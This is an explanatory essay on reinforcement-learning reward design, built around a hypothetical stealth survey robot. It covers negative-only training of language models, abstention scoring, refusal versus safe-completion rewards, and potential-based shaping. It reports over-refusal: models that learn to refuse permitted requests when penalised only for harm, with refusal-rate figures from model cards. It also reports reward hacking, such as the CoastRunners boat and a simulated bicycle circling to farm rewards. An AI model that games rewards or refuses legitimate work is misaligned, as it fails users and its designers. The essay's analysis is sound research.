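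The most direct test would be to train a stealth robot with a reward for its task, then train it again without that reward. In the closest recent experiment, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) trained a wheeled robot in simulation and then ran it outdoors. The robot had to find scattered objects while limiting its exposure, as a rover might when monitoring endangered animals. It received separate rewards for finding objects, for stealth and for exploring the area.

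The researchers tried eight ways of weighting the three objectives, from balanced to highly specialised, with five training runs for each. They scored each method by hypervolume, which rises as a method does better on several objectives at once. Their method averaged 0.291, compared with 0.199 for an ordinary weighted sum and 0.200 for the best alternative. The real robot's path stayed out of the area it was supposed to avoid, except where it had to enter to locate its targets.

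The survey robot's designer would want that path, which trades a little exposure for results. But the experiment compares ways of combining rewards and does not isolate the effect of removing one. The new method gives each of the three objectives at least 5 per cent of the learning signal, so finding objects always has some influence. Other recent work on stealth also keeps the task in the reward. *HAVEN* (2025), for example, rewards a robot for progress towards its next subgoal. The closest comparison between agents with and without a task is still OpenAI's food experiment, where hiders with the same penalty for being seen built their forts in a different place once there was food.

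## Language models given only negative feedback

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than the hiding games because researchers can remove the learning signal from successes and keep the rest of the training the same. A model that learned only from its wrong answers to mathematics problems improved almost as much as models that also learned from right ones. But a penalty for harmful or false answers gives a model an incentive to refuse questions it could have answered well. Much of the difference arises because the mathematics model is also penalised for leaving an answer blank, whereas a model penalised only for harm can give a useless answer without penalty.

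### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on MATH, a set of 7,500 problems whose answers a program can check. Each model wrote eight answers per problem, and each answer scored +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Some copies of each model then learned only from the wrong answers, some only from the right ones and some from both. For copies that learned from only one kind of answer, the researchers had to turn off the usual step of subtracting the average reward, because when every reward is −1, the subtraction leaves only zeros to learn from.

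The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. Each figure is the percentage of problems the model answered correctly at least once in the stated number of tries. PPO and GRPO are standard methods that use both right and wrong answers.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
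| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers, plus right ones at weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only on wrong answers raised the model's MATH score with one try per problem by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO's. With 256 tries, its score stayed at 96.9. Before this training, the model could already solve nearly every problem occasionally, so the training mostly made its correct answers more frequent. On AIME with 256 tries, the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is only two of the competition's 30 problems, so it is less informative than it looks.

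After the initial gains, performance fell noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued the wrong-answer training for hundreds of steps. Adding the right answers back at a tenth of their normal weight prevented the decline.

### Why this penalty includes the task

This experiment penalizes every answer that is not right, including "I don't know" and a fluent solution to a different problem, so only right answers go unpunished.

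Penalizing only wrong answers provides the same information as rewarding only right ones. A wrong answer gets −1 and a right answer, which is ignored, gets 0. These are the rewards for success, 0 for wrong and 1 for right, with 1 subtracted from each. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a plain policy gradient, averaged over all possible answers, moves the model in the same direction whether it punishes wrong answers or rewards right ones.

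The survey robot's designer could write a penalty of this kind, in which the robot loses a point on every outing unless it brings back at least nine usable photographs without being noticed. The ridge, the stream and the charger would then score −1 every time, while the clearing would average −0.9 and the reeds −0.02. The robot would still never score above zero, but it would learn to go to the reeds. However, someone would have to count the photographs to apply this penalty.

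If the two one-sided training methods agree on average, their different results must come from the details of real training, such as the limited number of answers behind each update. Suppose a problem can be solved in two ways and the model happens to use the first. Rewarding that answer makes the second way less likely, while punishing a wrong answer makes both ways more likely. This fits the loss of variety in the model that learned only from right answers, whose score with 256 tries fell from 96.9 to 91.2.

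### What the model already knew

Punishing an answer discourages it without supplying a replacement, so the result depends on what the model does instead. A model trained on a lot of mathematics text has good alternatives available for mathematics problems, but not every model has them for every task.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested this by training models on tasks they were already good at and tasks they were not. Training only on wrong answers worked well on the tasks the models were good at. On logic puzzles where they were weak, training only on right answers consistently did better. Training on wrong answers kept the models' choices more varied on these puzzles, but this did not help, presumably because few of the alternatives were any good.

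*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on only right answers or only wrong answers damaged reasoning, and that the damage grew as training continued. On a mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family, training on only wrong answers merely matched DAPO when each model had 32 tries. The paper concludes that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for certain models. Zhu and colleagues also list their focus on Qwen models as a limitation.

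Wrong answers can still be surprisingly informative to a model that has the relevant knowledge. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, fine-tuned one copy of a language model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They scored each possible answer by how much more likely it was under the first copy than under the second. With Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on right answers alone raised accuracy from 60 to 66 per cent, while using both copies raised it to 81 per cent. Most of the gain came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, where accuracy rose by nearly 15 points, although so few wrong answers could hardly have taught the model much science.

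Replacing the first copy with the original model gave a similar jump in accuracy, so the right answers were not essential. Plausible wrong answers worked best. For a question about chemical compounds, "salt water" worked better than a phrase about playing the piano, though even unrelated phrases raised accuracy to about 70 per cent.

This method trains the second copy to imitate mistakes and subtracts its preferences during scoring, instead of using penalties. The tests were also multiple-choice, so the model had to pick one of the listed answers. Like the survey robot without its charger, it could not avoid mistakes by doing nothing.

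### When "I don't know" is free

Now suppose a model can decline to answer. A right answer scores 0, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores

p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = −(1 − p)

on average. This is never above 0, so abstaining is never worse than answering, and it is strictly better unless the model is certain. A model that is 98 per cent sure loses 0.02 points by answering, exactly what the survey robot loses by going to the reeds instead of staying at its charger. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

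Ordinary tests have the opposite fault because they give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wild guess scores at least as well on average as admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues' training reward has the same effect, because it penalizes "I don't know" as much as a mistake.

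A score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones can make both answering and abstaining worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c and abstaining earns 0, answering is better when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 3, the model should answer when it is more than 75 per cent confident. The table compares the average score for answering under the three rules. Abstaining scores 0 in every case.

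| Chance of being right | Right 0, wrong −1 | Right 1, wrong 0 | Right 1, wrong −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.8 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in each question. For a threshold t, the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t), which is 1 when t is 0.5 and 9 when t is 0.9. If the instructions do not state the penalty, they leave open how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one examiner will do badly with another. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence while the main leaderboards kept rewarding guesses.

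The right threshold doesn't help a model that misjudges how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, which gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and notes that such a rule supplies only an incentive. Suppose a model acts as though it were 80 per cent sure of answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time. With c = 3, it would keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question, while abstaining would score 0.

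### Harmless answers that don't help

A language model penalized only for harmful answers is safest refusing, just as one penalized only for errors is safest abstaining. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is harmful, a refusal and a careful, harmless explanation both receive the full reward. If there is even a small chance that a grader will judge the explanation harmful, the refusal scores higher on average.

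In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were already combining training signals for helpfulness and harmlessness, because an assistant that learns mainly to avoid harm tends to become evasive. Too much weight on harmlessness leads to needless refusals, while too much on helpfulness leads the assistant to give dangerous details.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones. This worked badly for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, where a general answer may be fine but a detailed one dangerous. The newer training scores the answer itself. One grader gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and the reward is

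r = h × s.

A fully unsafe answer earns 0 however helpful it is. A safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 earns 0.1, while an equally safe answer that offers a useful alternative might earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting something the model can do instead, so the model can earn a higher reward even when it must not do what the user asked.

The same formula would work for the survey robot. If photographs counted only on outings when the animals did not notice the robot, its average reward would be 9 × 0.98 = 8.82 in the reeds, 5 on the ridge and 0 at the charger.

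OpenAI tested the approach by training two otherwise similar models, one with the older refusal training and one with the new reward. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, the new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on the others. Among answers judged safe, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so part of the gain reflects what the new reward encouraged.

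Human reviewers provided a more independent check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent; the rest were ties. The experiment shows that a model can become more useful without becoming less safe when the reward distinguishes between safe answers. It does not isolate the effect of a penalty for harm, because the older training also taught the model to comply with safe requests.

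Developers also need to measure needless refusals, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about a model from late 2025, gives figures for both. The model passed 99.78 per cent of the tests with harmful requests and refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

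Results for 2026 models vary. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also needlessly refused requests more often. Its card for Opus 5 reports a better combination, with high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

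Some refusals come from separate filters rather than the model's training. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5, in which an older model took over on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one index. Another tester reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but accepted that the filters would still block some harmless uses as a precaution. These figures depend on how cautiously Anthropic set its filters, so they are not evidence of what a penalty taught the model.

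### When punishment goes too far

Even a penalty that covers every kind of failure can damage a model if little else guides the learning. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied language models that learn to answer questions by searching for information over several turns. After a certain point in training, their output turned into mixtures of letters and symbols, then into endless repetition. Negative advantages had dominated for almost all of training. The paper attributes the collapse to training that kept punishing well-formed sentences because the final answer was wrong, with too few successes to keep the model writing normal language. The evidence is that the two trends were closely associated, so other causes may have contributed.

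It can also be easier for a model to reduce a penalty than to answer correctly. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a model received a bonus for short correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty that grew with the length of wrong ones. It could reduce that penalty by reasoning less, even if its answers didn't improve. With stronger penalties, the model generally collapsed sooner into very short reasoning and lower accuracy, although the timing was irregular. Removing the penalty on wrong answers prevented the collapse in one run but not in another with a different starting point.

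Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, explain why some negative feedback can help and too much can be ruinous. They study learning from a fixed record of past actions, which the algorithm uses again and again. Let p be the total weight of the good examples and q that of the bad ones, with ρ = q/p. If m₊ is the average good example and m₋ the average bad one, the policy settles around

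m₊ + [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × (m₊ − m₋)

as long as ρ is below 1 and this point is attainable. The bad examples push the policy past the good ones, to the side away from the bad.

If the good examples average 10 on some scale and the bad ones average 8, the policy settles at 12 when ρ = 0.5, at 18 when ρ = 0.8, and at 28 when ρ = 0.9. Once the bad examples outweigh the good ones, there is no stable point. The formula doesn't determine whether 12 is better than 10, which depends on the task.

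Huo and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated task where they placed the best action beyond the good examples. As they strengthened the negative feedback, reward first rose above what the good examples alone could achieve, then fell, and at the highest strengths the policy collapsed. They could prevent the collapse by removing or limiting the bad examples furthest from the policy's current behavior, but removing nearby ones made little difference. Their remedy therefore keeps nearby bad examples at full strength and reduces the influence of distant ones.

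Another test used a small language model that had to combine four numbers to reach a target. With eight tries per puzzle, the model solved 15.7 per cent of the puzzles when trained with only negative feedback and 14.0 per cent when trained only on good examples. Each figure is the best result from a search over settings, with two training runs per setting, so the difference is weak evidence.

Reusing old punishments would be especially harmful for the survey robot. Suppose it chooses equally among the reeds, the ridge and the charger, and the animals notice it once in the reeds. If the algorithm applies that record four times with a step size of 1, the probability of going to the reeds falls from one third to about 0.3 per cent. With fresh outings, the average update took about 350 repetitions to lower that probability to one tenth. Each time the algorithm reuses the stored detection, it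 penalises the reeds at nearly full strength, even long after the robot has stopped going there.

### Where the information about the task comes from

Experiments with simulated agents also suggest that much of the learning can come from negative feedback, provided something in the training specifies the task. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to reach different points on a plane with an obstacle in the middle. When the agent missed its goal, one training signal treated the attempt as a success at reaching the place where it ended up, and the other compared that place with the goal.

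With only the first signal, the agent got stuck, because every failure counted as a success at something else. With only the second, which the paper calls negative feedback, it improved slowly. Using both gave the best average result over five runs. The first signal helped most early in training, and negative feedback mattered more as the agent improved.

However, the negative signal also rewarded the agent for reaching its goal, because it estimated how close the agent had come. An agent that stayed where it was would usually have scored badly. The signal was therefore much more like the penalty for wrong answers than the penalty for detection.

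In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (Poole and Lee, 2026), simulated agents learned their task by imitating recorded demonstrations, only some of which showed the desired behaviour. In the navigation tasks, the agents had to reach a goal by a particular route, with hazards on either side that they could not see. A person watched the poor recordings and marked actions as good or bad, and training made the good actions more likely and the bad ones less likely.

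Removing the positive marks hardly changed the results on two navigation tasks, but adding positive marks to the good recordings helped with Walker2D, a simulated walking body with far more possible actions. In all these tests, the agents were still imitating the good recordings, so they had examples of the job even when every mark was negative. When Poole and Lee used the marks as an ordinary reward, without their new method, performance could drop sharply unless they added positive marks to the good recordings.

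## Adding a reward for task progress

The usual fix for a detection-only reward is to add a term that depends on the task. The term can reward a finished result, such as usable photographs, or progress towards it, such as metres driven towards the nest. Either can distinguish between options that the penalty scores equally. But a badly chosen weight, or a term that rewards the same progress twice, causes new failures.

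### How many photographs a detection costs

Suppose the survey robot's written reward is the number of usable photographs minus a penalty of L for a detection. As the earlier comparison of weights showed, the clearing is best when L is below about 1.14, the reeds when L is between 1.14 and 200, and the ridge when L is above 200, while the charger is never best.

At the lower limit, the clearing's one extra photograph exactly offsets its extra 0.88 chance of detection. At the upper limit, the reeds' four extra photographs over the ridge's five exactly offset their 0.02 chance of detection. The stream never has the highest average reward either, because the reeds yield more photographs with a lower chance of detection. The table gives each place's average reward for four values of L.

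| L | Clearing | Stream | Reeds | Ridge | Charger | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 8.98 | 5 | 0 | clearing |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 8.8 | 5 | 0 | reeds |
| 150 | −125 | −52 | 6 | 5 | 0 | reeds |
| 300 | −260 | −112 | 3 | 5 | 0 | ridge |

The designer may have misjudged the risk of detection in the reeds. If that risk is q instead of 0.02, the ridge has a higher expected reward than the reeds when L exceeds 4/q. With L at 10, the reeds remain the better choice until q reaches 0.4, so a rough estimate of the risk is good enough. With L at 150, the ridge becomes better once q passes about 0.027.

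The new term also strengthens the learning signal. When the robot splits its time equally among the reeds, the ridge and the charger, the detection-only reward pushes no score by more than 0.0044 per update. With photographs in the reward and L at 10, the pushes are +1.4 for the reeds, +0.13 for the ridge and −1.53 for the charger. About 95 per cent of groups of eight outings contain no detection, so the robot learns nothing from them under the detection-only reward. With photographs included, all eight rewards match in only about one group in 2,300, assuming each place yields the same number of photographs every time.

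If the reward is for usable photographs, someone has to judge which ones are usable, and the robot gets no feedback until it has taken some. A robot can usually estimate its distance from a target at every step, so navigation tasks often reward the robot for getting closer.

### The parts of a stealth robot's reward

The robot in *HAVEN* has to cross a simulated square, 20 metres on a side, while moving enemies watch parts of it. Randomly placed obstacles provide cover. A trained network picks the next subgoal, and a hand-written controller drives the robot there. At each step the network's reward is

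r = w_p × (previous distance to subgoal − current distance) − w_e × exposed − w_c × collided − w_t

where "exposed" and "collided" are 1 if the event happened at that step and 0 otherwise. The robot also gets a bonus for reaching a subgoal, another for reaching the final goal, and a penalty if it runs out of time.

| Term | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the subgoal | The robot gets no feedback on its direction until it arrives |
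| Exposure | The robot crosses open ground whenever that is quicker |
| Collision | The robot cuts corners through obstacles |
| Cost per step | The robot can wait in cover for free |
| Arrival bonuses | Stopping just short pays almost as much as arriving |
| Time-out penalty | Hiding until the end costs no more than the steps it takes |

Measuring progress toward a subgoal makes detours easier to learn. The best route may begin by moving away from the final goal to get behind an obstacle, and a reward term based on distance to the final goal would penalize the robot for those first steps.

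*Robot path planning using deep reinforcement learning* (Quiñones-Ramírez, Ríos-Martínez and Uc-Cetina, 2023) compares two robots, one trained with a constant penalty at every step and one without. Both received a reward at each step for moving towards the goal, 10 points for reaching it and −10 for a collision. The robot with the step penalty reached the goal in 96.9 per cent of test runs, taking 79 steps on average, while the other reached it in 67.9 per cent and took 173 steps. With new starting points and goals, the success rates fell to 35.5 and 22.6 per cent. Each set of figures comes from a single trained robot, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

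A penalty for each step can also backfire when a bad event ends the run. Suppose the survey robot loses 1 point and its run ends if it is detected, and it loses 0.01 points for every step. A lost robot with 200 steps left would lose 2 points if it kept wandering, so it would do better by getting itself detected. The penalty for detection has to exceed the total step penalties the robot could avoid by ending the run early.

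*HAVEN* compared its robot with several others in 100 random layouts, with 50 runs in each.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average steps exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HAVEN* | 97% | 4% | 2.38 |
| *HAVEN* without memory | 90% | 20% | 4.20 |
| Dynamic Window Approach | 84% | 40% | 17.23 |
| Hand-written controller alone | 49% | 2% | 5.98 |
| EnCoMP | 42% | 4% | 3.67 |

(The paper's text gives *HAVEN*'s success rate as 99 per cent, not 97.) The Dynamic Window Approach, a standard planner, reached the goal in about half *HAVEN*'s time but spent far longer in the enemies' view. The hand-written controller rarely hit anything but failed to reach the goal in half its runs. Neither learned from *HAVEN*'s reward, so their results illustrate rushing and excessive caution but don't show what would happen if the designer changed the reward's weights. *HAVEN* also excludes any subgoals the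 enemies can see before the network chooses one, which should reduce exposure whatever the reward.

Hossain, Faridee and colleagues (2024) trained EnCoMP, an earlier system for outdoor robots, on about six hours of recorded driving instead of letting it learn by trial and error. Its reward function rewards the robot for driving through cover and getting closer to the goal, and penalizes it for collisions and exposure to threats. It has no step penalty or arrival bonus. A robot that shuttled back and forth under the trees would therefore keep collecting the reward for cover, while its gains and losses in distance cancelled out.

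In outdoor tests with a real robot, EnCoMP reached its goal in 91 to 95 per cent of runs and was exposed for 10.5 to 14.5 per cent of the time, depending on the terrain. It did much worse in *HAVEN*'s simulation, where the enemies move. Hossain and colleagues had assumed that the surroundings would stay still, so the difference is only weak evidence about which reward is better.

Neither paper tested its robot without the progress term. *HAVEN* removed the memory, and Hossain and colleagues removed the part that estimates threats. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) did remove the progress term, in a task where a simulated arm has to reach a target beyond two pillars it cannot see. With the full reward, the arm reached the target without a collision in 94.3 per cent of trials. Without the progress term, it still did so in 93.7 per cent,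 averaged over 30 training runs. But Hao kept an overlapping part of the reward, a penalty at every step for the arm's distance from the target. The progress term was therefore unnecessary alongside that penalty, but the experiment does not show that the arm could have learned the task without either.

### Progress adds up to ending close

Without discounting, the progress payments on a trip collapse into a single difference. If d₀ is the starting distance, d₁ the distance after one step and so on, then

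(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_N₋₁ − d_N) = d₀ − d_N

because every distance in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The route does not matter, and a robot that retreats pays back what it earned. What remains is a payment for finishing closer than it started.

Suppose the survey robot's charger is 100 metres from the nest, the ridge 40, the stream 20, the reeds 10 and the clearing 5. The designer keeps the penalty of 1 for a detection, adds a reward of 0.01 for each metre of progress, and stops scoring once the robot finishes at its chosen place.

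| Option | Progress payment | Expected detection penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clearing | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| B, stream | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| C, reeds | 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| D, ridge | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E, charger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reward ranks all five options in the same order as the designer does, even though it doesn't include the number of photographs, because places nearer the nest happen to yield more of them. Any rate between about 0.0007 and 0.18 per metre makes the reeds the best option. If a bush blocked the view from the reeds, the robot would still go to the reeds.

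The progress reward also depends on when scoring stops. If the designer keeps scoring until the robot has driven home, the robot ends every outing where it started, 100 metres from the nest, so its progress adds up to zero wherever it went. Only the detection penalty is left, and the ridge and the charger score the same again.

### Shaping that leaves the best policies alone

Some designers want a progress signal that helps the agent learn without changing what it should learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to write one. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

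F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

The proof uses the same cancellation as before. Over a run of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start).

The agent cannot affect Φ(start). If the potential at the end is 0, every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the best policies stay the best. The same holds for a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the first term then approaches 0.

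Klassen (2016) proves the result by looking at one decision at a time in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

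This guarantee is a problem for a designer who starts from the detection-only reward. Suppose the survey robot's potential is −0.01 times its distance from the nest, with no discounting and a potential of 0 once the outing ends. If the robot drives to the ridge, it earns 0.6 on the way, as the potential rises from −1 to −0.4, and another 0.4 when the outing ends and the potential rises to 0. If it stays at the charger, it earns nothing until the outing ends, when the potential rises from −1 to 0 and it earns 1.0. Both total 1.0, so the ridge still ties with the charger.

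*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a general version of this tie. If the original reward is zero except at a goal and the final potential is 0, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the incentive to finish at a goal must come from the original reward. The survey robot's designer therefore has to reward the photographs first, and can then add shaping to help the robot find them.

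*HAVEN*'s progress term looks almost the same as shaping, with the negative distance as the potential, but it leaves out γ. The omission changes the objective slightly. Since

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′),

plain progress equals pure shaping plus a small extra reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and distance as the measure, the extra part charges the robot 1 per cent of its remaining distance per step. The robot therefore has a lasting reason to be close, on top of any payment for where it finishes.

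Many designers accept such changes. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms that lack Ng and colleagues' guarantee. A designer whose reward depends only on detection needs to add a term that changes the best policy.

### How shaping affects the speed of learning

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains why shaping can help without changing the goal. A Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with each state's potential added to its Q-value estimates. Shaping therefore acts as a set of initial guesses, which the agent gradually corrects through experience.

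An agent's first guesses matter most when two options earn the same reward. The greedy Q-learner described earlier stayed at the charger or moved to the ridge depending on the order of its options. Shaping that favoured the ridge might lead such a learner to go there. But that choice would also be arbitrary, because it would depend on the learner's first guesses while both places still earned the same reward.

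A good potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the best possible value of each state as its potential, which is about as informative as a potential can be. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but when they were −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

Discounting can also make the reward for a small step forward negative. Suppose the survey robot's potential is the number of metres it has moved closer to the nest. Halfway there, the potential is 50, and a move of 0.4 metres forward earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.10. The robot would have to advance more than about half a metre in that step to get a positive reward. Later rewards make up for this, but a robot that has just started learning may treat the step as a mistake.

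### End states and time-outs

The guarantee depends on the potential being 0 when a run stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Counting the reward and the discounted potential, entering the first state gives 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.10.

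Setting both potentials to 0 solves the problem. Grześ shows that the designer must also use 0 for whatever state the agent is in when time runs out, because the run ends there too. That state can keep its normal potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a network trained to supply the potentials may not learn the final value, so the designer has to set it by hand.

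*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* leaves the final potentials in place, giving up the guarantee in return for a stronger effect on learning. The survey robot's designer faces the same choice. If the reward already counts photographs, setting the final potential to 0 keeps the shaping from distorting that reward. If the reward counts only detections, the ridge is better than the charger only because of the potential left there, so the designer needs to keep it.

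### Circling for repeated progress

A progress term fails badly if it rewards every move towards the goal without penalizing moves away from it. Klassen's slides describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

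Klassen illustrates the problem with a short path. The agent loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 for a step toward the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. One step forward and one back bring in 2 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth long enough can collect more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. If a step back loses another 3 points, the pair loses 2 points in total and the agent has no reason to repeat it.

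The best-known case is a boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game *CoastRunners*, players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score by hitting targets along the route. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed which policy was best. If the game had rewarded each target only once, the agent could have earned points for only three hits in the lagoon.

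The survey robot would do the same if it earned 0.01 for each metre it moved towards the nest and lost nothing for moving back. Going back and forth nine times over a safe ten-metre stretch beside the charger would earn it 0.9, more than the 0.88 it averages by going to the reeds.

Even when a robot is penalised for retreating, changing subgoals can let it earn rewards for going back and forth. If *HAVEN*'s robot drove from one subgoal to another and back again, it would earn a progress reward on each leg for approaching its current target. It might also collect the arrival bonuses again. The penalty for each step makes this less attractive, and *HAVEN* describes its reward as penalising returns to earlier subgoals, although the formula has no separate term for them.

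One-time bonuses stop an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that they can still change which route the agent prefers, but describes repeated bonuses as more dangerous because they can favour long runs or a delayed finish. A large enough penalty per step also guards against repeated collection. Hao's progress term does not subtract points for retreat, but the arm can move at most 5 centimetres per step, which earns at most 0.05 points, and every step carries a 0.05-point penalty. Moving back and forth therefore loses points.

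Rewards for movement carry a similar risk. Xiong and Chen (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car-like robot to get out of tight dead ends. They rewarded speed and turning rate to discourage freezing, and also rewarded moving towards the exit. Escaping earns 500 points, but by their formulas, a robot driving in circles at full speed with the steering turned as far as it goes would earn about 4.6 points per step from the movement terms alone, or about 2,290 over a 500-step run. The walls of a narrow dead end probably leave no room for this, and the penalty for a collision is at least 100 points. In an open field, the same reward could teach a robot to drive in circles.

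Removing the option to stop doesn't solve the problem either. Quiñones-Ramírez and colleagues also trained robots only to avoid collisions, and gave them no way to stand still. They were concerned that the robots might learn to move in circles, so they tested them on a walled circuit too narrow to circle in.

### Rushing and freezing

Once the robot has a reason to set out, the weights on exposure and time determine how it travels. Two routes to the same goal earn the same total progress reward if the reward isn't discounted, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The robot takes the slower, more hidden route if that route reduces the exposure penalty by more than it increases the time penalty.

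In an invented run with a reward like *HAVEN*'s, the goal is 10 metres away, each metre of progress earns 1 and each step costs 0.1. The direct route takes 20 steps, 8 of them in view. The covered route takes 45 steps, 1 of them in view. The robot can also hide for all 100 steps of the run. Leaving out the bonuses, the totals are

- 8 − 8w_e for the direct route,
- 5.5 − w_e for the covered route, and
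- −10 for hiding.

The robot rushes if w_e is below about 0.36, takes the covered route between 0.36 and 15.5, and hides above 15.5. Adding a bonus of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 10 for running out of time would raise the upper limit to 35.5 without changing the lower one. The robot would then travel at higher values of w_e, but its choice between rushing and taking the covered route would stay the same.

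The range of workable weights is narrower during training. An unskilled robot might be in view for 20 of the 45 steps on the covered route. Without the bonuses, hiding earns more reward than its best attempt at that route once w_e passes 0.78, so a weight of 5 would suit a skilled robot but could stop an unskilled one from attempting the route and improving. The robot arm described earlier ignored its targets under a heavy collision penalty for the same reason. Starting with a low weight and raising it gradually might help. Alternatively, the designer could set a limit on detections and let the algorithm adjust the weight.

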